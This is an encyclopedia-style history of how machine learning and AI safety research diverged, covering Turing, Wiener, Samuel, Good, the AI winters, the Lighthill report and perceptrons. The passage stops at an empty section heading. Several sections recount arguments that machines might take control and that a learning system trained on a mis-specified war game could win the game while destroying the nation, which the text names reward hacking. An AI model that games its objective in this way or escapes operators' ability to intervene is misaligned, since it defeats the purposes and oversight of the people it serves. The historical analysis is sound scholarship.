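# The historical division between machine learning research and AI safety

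## The two communities and the question they once shared

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that builds systems by fitting their behaviour to data or experience instead of writing it out by hand. AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophic behaviour. From roughly the late 1960s to the 2010s, mostly different people did the two kinds of work, but the fields had a common starting point. The scientists who first argued seriously that people might lose control of computers were thinking about computers that learn, and the man who answered one of them in print had built the best-known learning program of the day.

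That program played checkers, a game that can illustrate the difference between symbolic AI and machine learning. A programmer can write a checkers strategy rule by rule for the machine to follow. Symbolic AI works in this way, with the computer manipulating explicit symbols by coded rules of logic and search. One example is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in 1956 at the Dartmouth College workshop that founded AI as a discipline. It ran a fixed script that its makers had written by hand. In machine learning, the programmer leaves part of the strategy open, and the program adjusts that part as it plays, according to which games it wins. A neural network is a learning system of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and it has dominated the field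 since about 2012.

In AI safety, alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Much of the safety literature concerns such risks, and Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses the term "AI existential safety" for this work. Burden calls most of the thinking before the turn of the millennium extremely speculative. That is true of much of it, though one early paper started from a working machine.

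The two groups differed in their people, methods, publication venues and funders. Machine learning researchers built systems, measured their performance and published in computer science journals and conferences. They were funded at first mostly by government grants and later also by company salaries. People who worried about controlling AI wrote conceptual arguments and, from about 2000, mathematics about idealised decision makers. They published in books, philosophy journals and online forums, and private donors funded much of their work. Some researchers worked in both groups throughout.

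### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, because he thought the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would not settle it. To build a machine that played the game well, he suggested programming a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A programmer would write the mechanism and education would fill in the rest, which Turing guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child.

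A programmer who follows this plan writes the notebook but not what ends up in it. Turing did not discuss what that means for control in his passage on the child machine, but he did the following year in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel argued with a guest speaker. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) questioned the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." Turing again imagined the machine as a pupil, and he proposed giving its teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Pleasure tends to fix the machine's present way of acting, while pain breaks up fixed habits and lets them change or vary at random again. This is an early sketch of what researchers now call reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward and punishment.

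Turing then asked his listeners to suppose that such machines were a real possibility. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes the core of his argument. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon surpass human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and pointed to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, which raises that prospect and includes a call to stop all further mechanical progress. He explained why he expected machines to become cleverer than people, but not why that would put them in charge, and he offered no remedy.

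Writers disagree about how seriously Turing meant any of this. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the passage as a joke, in Butler's manner, at the expense of people who feared machines. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) calls Turing a voice of sanity amid the hysteria of the time. It points out that in 1951 he described the prospect of machines superseding humans as "remote", and that a year later he said it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test. He may well have been teasing, but his reasons do not depend on his tone, and he could have thought the event remote and still expected it. What matters for the later history is that he was talking about a machine that somebody teaches.

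### Wiener's argument from a checkers program

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener had an existing machine to cite. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured to a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published the adapted text on 6 May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. Wiener thought it was dangerous to infer from this opinion, as people did, that a machine must stay subject to its maker, who can step in at any moment and change its policy.

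His evidence was the checkers program at International Business Machines (IBM). He explained it by starting from a simpler device. The simplest game-playing machine looks at a few factors in each position, such as the value of the pieces gained or lost and how freely they can move, and gives each factor a numerical weight. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the factors and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ the weights, then in the simplest (linear) case the machine scores a move as

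score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

and plays the move with the highest score. As long as the weights stay fixed the machine plays rigidly, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again. The learning version stops now and then to go over the record of past games. It works out which weights would have corresponded best to games won as opposed to games lost or drawn, and it plays on with those. The designers still pick the factors. Nobody picks the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener reported, such a machine was markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it, and its originality showed in the weighting of its strategy as well as in single moves.

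He acknowledged that the machine was clumsy in the endgame, because it used one strategy for the whole game and a nearly empty board needs a different one. Learning machines were only fair amateurs at chess. Friends of his expected machines to reach master level in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to give a date himself because he was not a chess expert. He also thought the brain would remain better at some level of thought for a long time.

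Wiener's argument from checkers to danger depended on timing. He granted that people may sooner or later understand every element of a machine they have built. But a machine works far faster than its operator, who may grasp what it is doing only when it is too late to intervene. Learning makes this worse, because the designer of a machine that sets its own policy loses working knowledge of how it reaches its conclusions. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him where his limbs are. Even a working off switch does not help an operator who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

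The bottle factory has a second fault, because maximum output was never what the owner wanted. Wiener illustrated this kind of fault with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to practise on a war game, and somebody would have to define winning. If that definition differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won the game but destroyed the nation. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for the general fault, in which a system scores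 well on the measure it was trained on without doing what the measure was meant to represent.

Wiener concluded that if we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The checkers program supports only part of this argument. It showed that a learning machine can surprise and defeat its programmer, but not that anyone would have trouble stopping one, since a person at IBM could have switched the computer off mid-game and lost nothing. For the rest, Wiener expected that people would give learning machines jobs that are fast and hard to undo. He also compared the machine to a slave, whose master wants both intelligence and obedience, although complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This argument is looser than the one about speed because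 it rests on an analogy with human beings who had wishes of their own, and nothing in the checkers program corresponds to those wishes.

### What Samuel denied

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the checkers program, and his 1959 paper on it has "machine learning" in the title. He replied to Wiener in *Science* before the end of 1960, using Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Samuel (1962) still held this position two years later in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as an attempt to give machines some perplexing problems that should rightfully be theirs.

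Samuel gave his reasons most fully in comments he drafted at Stanford for an edition of Wiener's collected works. He was commenting on a calmer paper from the early 1950s, which Samuel (1981) used against Wiener's position of 1960. In the early paper, Wiener had written that machines do not threaten humanity with any will or purpose of their own, and that their dangers are only our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form. Computers had since become far faster, smaller, cheaper and more reliable, but Samuel thought this conclusion was "still valid" because people build into a machine whatever harm it does. He said that those who followed the later Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings" and doing science and civilisation a disservice. He attributed the change in Wiener to an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought events had shown the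 fears to be largely unjustified.

Samuel thought the early Wiener had underrated computers. He expected them to move into many of the fields that Wiener had considered closed to them, and he remarked that Wiener's fears would have been much greater had he foreseen the new chips. The two men therefore differed little about what computers could do. They also didn't differ over whether machines have a will, at least in Wiener's main argument, because his war machine has no will of its own and only follows the rules for victory. They even agreed that the fault begins with people. When an interviewer asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said that there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

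Samuel and Wiener agreed that the fault would be human but disagreed about what followed from that. Samuel concluded that the computer was the wrong thing to blame. Wiener thought people might notice their initial mistake too late to correct it, because the machine would be acting quickly and on weights that nobody had chosen. Their disagreement rests on a factual question, which is whether people who give a learning machine the wrong goal find out soon enough to fix it. The answer surely differs from one machine to another, and in 1960 neither man had a machine that could seriously test it. Samuel later judged that the fears had proved unfounded, but by his own account computers in 1981 still mainly stored and processed information, and the automatic factory had not fully arrived. His verdict is therefore weak evidence about fast learning machines in charge of irreversible decisions.

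Opinion was already shifting on the narrower point about originality. The British statistician I. J. Good recalled a cliché of computing symposia, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do except when it goes wrong. Good (1962) wrote that the cliché had been useful for beginners but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems.

### Good's intelligence explosion

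Good is better known for an argument he published in 1965, which Burden quotes in full. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. According to Muehlhauser, Good had described the idea as early as 1959, along with the need to give such a machine goals friendly to humans.

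The first steps of Good's argument follow from the definition, but the explosion does not, because it depends on how hard each further improvement is. If each new machine adds half as much to the designers' ability as the one before, the process could go on forever without the total gain reaching twice the first step. If the gains hold steady or grow, there is no such limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not supply the premise his argument needs about the rate of return on design effort.

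His remark on control is a proviso at the end, where he says that people need invent nothing more, provided the machine is "docile enough" to explain how to control it. This leaves the problem of control to the machine itself, which is strange because people would already need some control over the machine to trust its advice.

Good's argument also differed from Wiener's in a way that mattered later. Wiener's warning was about a machine that rewrites its own weights, so anyone who wanted to pursue it had reason to study how such machines behave. Good's definition does not mention learning. It covers any machine that can out-think people, by whatever method, so a reader could extend the argument without knowing anything about checkers programs or neural networks. The writer Vernor Vinge extended it in a 1993 essay that drew heavily on Good and popularized the word "singularity", meaning a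 point beyond which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. He also raised the possibility of human extinction. Other scientists did not think highly of such ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took catastrophic risks seriously enough to write *Our Final Century* about them, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or even beyond it.

### Timeline, 1950 to 2026

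Burden divides the history of safety thinking into speculation up to about 2000, formal work on rational agents until about 2014, and a growing amount of experimental work since then. These periods are shown below alongside the main events in AI research.

| Year | Building the machines | Worrying about control |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 | Turing proposes the child machine; Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds build SNARC, an early neural network machine | Turing talks of machines taking control |
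| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop founds AI as a discipline | |
| 1959–60 | Samuel publishes his work on a checkers program that learns | Wiener and Samuel argue in *Science* |
| 1965 | | Good publishes the intelligence explosion argument |
| 1969 | Minsky and Seymour Papert attack perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network | |
| 1974 | The US and British governments stop funding undirected AI research | |
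| 1980s | Companies build a billion-dollar industry, largely on expert systems, which apply hand-written rules | |
| 1993 | | Vinge publishes his essay on the singularity |
| 2000 | | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2005 | | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2012 | Deep learning takes off, beginning with image recognition | |
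| 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2017 | Researchers at Google introduce the transformer, the network design behind current language models | |
| 2022–26 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and investment in AI booms | Companies that train the largest models run safety teams of their own |

### Five explanations of the division

There are at least five competing accounts of why the two communities drew apart after the 1960s. One is that the AI winters, periods when inflated promises failed and funding dried up, led researchers who wanted grants to avoid talk of human-level machines and their dangers. Another is that symbolic AI pushed learning research out of the field, and with it the kind of machine that had first raised the worry. A third is that computers were for decades too weak to run any learning system capable enough for its control to be worth studying. A fourth is that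 the two groups worked in separate organisations, published in separate places and had separate funding, so neither had much occasion to read the other's work. Finally, some machine learning researchers would say that nothing needs explaining, because it was sound scientific caution to wait until there were systems on which anyone could test the claims.

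## The view that the AI winters made long-range questions taboo

Anyone who warns that machines may escape human control is also predicting that machines will become very capable. In a field with a record of failed predictions, a researcher can lose a grant for making another prediction. On this view, researchers who had lost money and standing over broken promises learned to keep quiet about human-level machines, and so about their dangers, without anyone having to decide that the dangers were off limits.

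### Early promises and the Lighthill report

Early AI researchers made large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, co-author of the Logic Theorist, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) and writes that the health of the field depended on persuading sponsors that spectacular success was near. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, on expensive computers, and they had nothing to sell. Their main sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Funding could disappear quickly, as American funding for machine translation did after a scientific panel published a damning report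 in 1966.

The document that best supports the taboo explanation comes from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science there, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding, and finished his survey in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and comments from specialists. John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says the survey was meant to help the Council decide on requests for AI funding. Haigh goes further, saying the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. On either account, AI researchers had reason to fear for their grants.

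Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. He found respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. The third category, which he called "building robots", covered machines and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. It was supposed to join the other two into one science, but he judged that it had failed. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows very rapidly with the size of the store. Ten facts can form about a thousand groups, and 20 facts about a million. He concluded that a general-purpose problem solver "seems as remote as ever".

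"Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. He counted this among the "wild predictions" still being made about robots, and suggested checking earlier predictions against results before believing new ones. He refused to look beyond the end of the century himself, because he thought such speculation too uncertain to mention or to use in any decision about research. His list of people whose views he drew on includes I. J. Good, who had published the intelligence explosion argument seven years earlier. By Lighthill's rule, a funding body would have disregarded Good's argument without needing to find a mistake in it.

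Lighthill came close to the question of control only once. He wrote that programs might one day help with industrial and economic planning, but that there would always be "serious difficulties" in establishing that such a program's plans and decisions must be acceptable. Wiener had made much the same point about his war machine, but Lighthill gave it only half a sentence before moving on to learning programs.

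An overview that accompanies the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. This strongly supports the first half of the explanation. The second half, that researchers then stopped talking about danger, requires evidence that they had talked about it before, and Lighthill's survey contains none.

### The 1984 panel and the collapse of expert systems

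By 1984, funding for AI had recovered. Companies were buying expert systems, which used rules that engineers had gathered by interviewing human specialists. Governments were also spending heavily, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Yet the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a session at its annual meeting on the possibility that the field might collapse. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that session.

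Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme would collapse, every startup would fail, the large companies would lose interest, and a backlash would cut off funding for the whole field. In this scenario, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think it likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

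His Yale colleague Roger Schank described how the collapse might happen. Large corporations were setting up AI groups, and many of the people in them had little training beyond reading an AI book. When the groups failed to deliver, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and government research funding would suffer along with the commercial projects. Ten years earlier, Eugene Charniak had told Schank that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. Schank now admitted that he had not, and that he might not manage it in fifty.

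An audience member from a very large company said that its four-person AI group was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" and was moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that even five years earlier AI people had gone around saying they would clone the human mind. This had scared him because he thought his colleagues were mistaking big theories for strong ones, not because of anything a cloned mind might do. His remark is the closest the transcript comes to a taboo on human-level machines, since he treated talk of them as a sign of poor scientific judgement.

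Two panellists doubted a crash was coming. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the most famous expert system, thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue. He also said that most of the agency's AI work had stayed intact when it cut its speech recognition programme in the 1970s, though he was not there at the time and had heard this from others.

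Drew McDermott turned out to be right. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains the failure through John McDermott's system XCON, which configured orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, and its leaders moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work.

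Haigh also reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that some corporate AI groups carried on under other names and that the idea behind expert systems returned in the 1990s as "business logic". In 1991 the robot builder Rodney Brooks, who later ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He described the field as retreating into specialised subproblems.

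Brooks's sentence is close to what the taboo explanation predicts, but it doesn't show whether his colleagues were afraid to talk about human-level intelligence or had simply found out how hard it was to achieve. The change of labels is also ambiguous. Haigh writes that the winter stigmatised the words "artificial intelligence", and that until recently people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning or deep learning. But he gives a second reason too. Symbolic AI dominated groups such as the AAAI, and neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. Researchers may therefore have avoided the label to protect their grants or just because they felt unwelcome.

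### Krueger's testimony

The evidence so far is about discussing human-level machines, and direct testimony about discussing their dangers is harder to find. Some of the clearest comes from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, who gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Krueger was already worried that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction when he learned about deep learning from online lectures in 2012. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's leaders, hoping to hear good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He told the committee that extinction risk was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He thinks this set back public discussion of the risk by years.

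Krueger's account deserves considerable weight because he was there. But he was speaking as a campaigner, in a statement that called for international action to slow or pause AI development, and he named no one who had lost a post or a grant. He also does not distinguish between colleagues who weren't thinking about extinction and colleagues who were but hid it, though he may have met both. A taboo would have had little to suppress if nobody was thinking about extinction, but a newcomer might easily have concluded that nobody was if people were hiding it.

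The bigger difficulty is that Krueger entered the field in the year deep learning took off, so the fear he describes dates from a boom. It is plausible that the stigma outlasted the budget cuts that produced it, since the professors of 2012 had built their careers during the slump and may have taught their students the same caution. This also fits Haigh's finding that the AI label stayed tainted into the 2010s. The explanation would be more convincing with testimony from someone who wanted to write about loss of control in the 1990s, when money was short, and decided it was too risky.

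### What the membership and attendance figures show

The explanation also holds only if the winters happened at the right time. Histories usually describe two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s onwards, but Haigh argues that the first never happened for the field at large. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, when Lighthill's survey appeared, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew by roughly 19% a year in the four years before the survey and by about 23% a year in the five years after it, supposedly the darkest of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

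Haigh's other source for the 1970s is Google's count of words in a large collection of English texts. The phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age. Its use then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. AI teaching expanded too. In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum for computer science had one AI course, an advanced elective. By 1991 AI and robotics was one of ten subject areas that every student was supposed to cover.

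The later slump does appear in the figures. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its late-1980s peak, and its use was still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010. But Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established AI professors moved to other areas. He also warns that the word counts may not reflect experience outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

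None of these figures shows what researchers felt free to say. Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and a member may have had no grant to lose. The word counts include critics of AI as well as supporters. Haigh calls his figures a first step and allows that DARPA's cuts may have hurt the few famous laboratories whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This matters because part of a field can sustain a taboo. If the few hundred people who reviewed papers and placed students had learned to avoid human-level AI, 3,500 society members could have followed their lead while the field grew. A proper test would need to count how many papers on human-level machines or their control were submitted, and how many were rejected, in each decade.

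The American cuts of the 1970s also had a political cause that had little to do with broken promises. According to Haigh, Congress was worried about military influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The obvious lesson for a laboratory that lost money this way was to propose something the armed forces could use, since keeping quiet about human-level intelligence would not have helped.

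The figures are a bigger problem for the view's timing. If the broad slump began only after 1986, the people who built learning machines and those who worried about control had already been apart for almost two decades by then. Fear of another winter could have kept them apart after that, but it could have started the separation only through the elite laboratories, where there is better evidence of a winter in the 1970s.

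### The boom years

Fear of overpromising also cannot explain why no safety field grew up when researchers were promising freely. In 1960 Simon forecast machines that could do everything people do, and he described the consequences, with more of the workforce pushing wheelbarrows and less of it in science and management. He showed no sign of treating either subject as taboo. Later in the decade Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, advised on the details of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The founders of AI were familiar with the idea of a machine turning on its operators, and ARPA was paying some of them generously at the time. Wiener and Good had both published their arguments by then, but no laboratory built a research programme on either.

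Something similar happened in the next boom. On the 1984 panel, M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, urged AI researchers "to get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He told them that the public's fears were as strong as its hopes, and that society expected physicists to concern themselves with arms control and chemists with toxic waste. By Frankenstein he meant the fear of losing one's job to a machine, and his other examples were surveillance and rigid, impersonal systems. He was not talking about machines taking control, but he was still asking the leaders of a rich field to take a position on the harm their work might do. No other panellist took up the suggestion. Schank, who spoke next, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and turned to what big business believed, and the panel went on discussing funding.

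The best reply is that researchers were uneasy even during the 1980s boom. Drew McDermott spoke of a "deep unease" among those who had been in AI for more than about four years, and who therefore remembered the 1970s. They were most afraid of overpromising when expectations were highest, because they then had the most to lose. The panel is therefore good evidence that the fear lasted through a boom, which makes the lack of a safety field in the 1980s a much weaker objection to the explanation than it first seems. The same reasoning helps explain why Krueger also encountered the taboo while funding was plentiful.

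This reply does not explain the silence of the 1960s, before the first AI winter. A defender can say that the field was then too small to have specialities, since SIGART had only about 600 members in 1969, and that a branch concerned with control might have grown later if the disappointments had not intervened. That could be true, but then the field's youth explains the early silence, and the winters explain only why the silence lasted.

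A taboo on discussing human-level machines also should not have stopped anyone from studying Wiener's simpler cases. His bottle factory required only an automatic process with the wrong goal. A cautious researcher in 1975 or 1990 could have worked on that problem without forecasting anything, and even presented it as the kind of modest, practical work that Lighthill wanted. The fear of seeming grandiose therefore does not explain why the problem attracted so little interest.

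The founders of AI had begun to distance themselves from Wiener before the first AI winter. Haigh's slides on AI as a brand include a later remark by McCarthy, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He did not want either to accept Wiener as a guru or to have to argue with him. The name dates from 1955, five years before Wiener published his warning in *Science*, so McCarthy cannot have chosen it to avoid arguing about that warning.

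## The view that symbolic AI pushed learning research out of the field

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to get away from cybernetics, but at first the name still covered learning machines. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the funding proposal for the Dartmouth workshop listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest, and Marvin Minsky was invited because he had worked on them. But by the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a couple of lines. If "AI" had come to mean programs written rule by rule, anyone thinking about its future would not have been considering the learning machines that worried Wiener.

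### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory designed the best-known neural network of the period, the Mark I Perceptron, with money from the US Navy. Its retina was a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed connections ran from the retina to 512 association units, each of which received input from at most 40 sensors. Training changed only the weights of the connections from the association units to eight output units. Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of those weights would sort the training examples correctly, his procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky doubted this at first but later acknowledged that Rosenblatt was right.

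The Navy announced the project to the press in 1958, and an Oklahoma newspaper connected learning machines with danger in its headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Such coverage embarrassed Rosenblatt. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people on both sides, quotes his complaint that it was one of the reasons other scientists had reacted badly to his work.

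Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt, and the two quarrelled publicly at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert then began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to some hostility and to being motivated partly by a belief that misguided practical applications of neural networks were wasting funds and effort. He said that other concerns mattered more, including the balance between romanticism and rigour in AI.

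### What Minsky and Papert proved

The usual illustration of their results is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a single unit that multiplies the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, the unit computes AND, because only the input (1, 1) takes the sum above 1.5. To compute XOR, the weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions at once:

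- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*
- (1, 0) must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*
- (0, 1) must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*
- (1, 1) must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions together imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t* and the last condition fails. Training cannot succeed because no weights satisfy all the conditions.

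Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves this problem. The hidden unit computes AND and sends its result to the output unit with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
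| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems were more general than this example. A perceptron already has association units, and one that receives both inputs could compute what the hidden unit computes. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the retina a single association unit must take input from for the machine to perform a given task. For parity, the task of telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, they proved that at least one unit must take input from the entire retina. XOR is parity on a retina of two points. They also studied connectedness, the task of telling whether the lit points form one object or several. For connectedness, the number of points grows without limit as the retina grows, and a 100 by 100 grid requires units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

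When each unit covers only a small patch, the proof for connectedness repeats the XOR argument. A disconnected figure can have two places, too far apart for any unit to cover both, where changing either one alone connects the figure but changing both leaves it disconnected. If the machine classifies a figure as connected when its sum is above zero, the original figure must have a sum *s* of zero or less, and the two changes must add amounts *a* and *b* such that *s* + *a* and *s* + *b* are both above zero. Both *a* and *b* are therefore positive. Because no unit covers both places, making both changes gives a sum of *s* + *a* + *b*, which is also above zero, so the machine wrongly classifies that figure as connected.

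These were serious limits for a machine that was supposed to work by combining many small observations, and Minsky and Papert pointed out that simple programs on ordinary computers could do both tasks. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that humans can't do them either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it doesn't help engineers who need a machine to do these tasks.

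Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Neural network researchers already knew that hidden units could overcome some of the limits of a single layer, but they had no good procedure for training them. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Papert later agreed that people had read too much into the book. He wrote that they took it as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

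### How symbolic AI won

By 1969, few neural network researchers were left for the book to discourage. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped in 1966, when funding for its Minos machine ran out, and moved to Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, was applying his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but he could not pay for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could give $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt never attracted money on that scale. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

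Olazaran argues that the evidence did not force researchers to abandon neural networks as a whole. In his account, symbolic AI won because it had the support of ARPA and the leading laboratories and the advantage of the digital computer, and its supporters then cited its victory as evidence for their approach. In 1976, Newell and Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for symbolic AI, a few years after funding for neural networks, its main competitor, had run out.

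He is right that a theorem about one-layer networks proves nothing about two-layer networks. But he also holds, as a principle of the sociology of science, that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a controversy, and his own material suggests that it explains part of the outcome here. Nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train a hidden layer, and a funding officer could notice that without being prejudiced against neural networks.

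Speculation about the future moved to symbolic AI along with the money. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article on Shakey that quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said this. The article also suggested that the Defense Department might have to surrender more and more military policy to machines. A mass-market magazine was presenting something like Good's intelligence explosion and Wiener's war machine in a story about a symbolic robot. The group that built the robot had been training neural networks four years earlier.

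### What the textbooks left out

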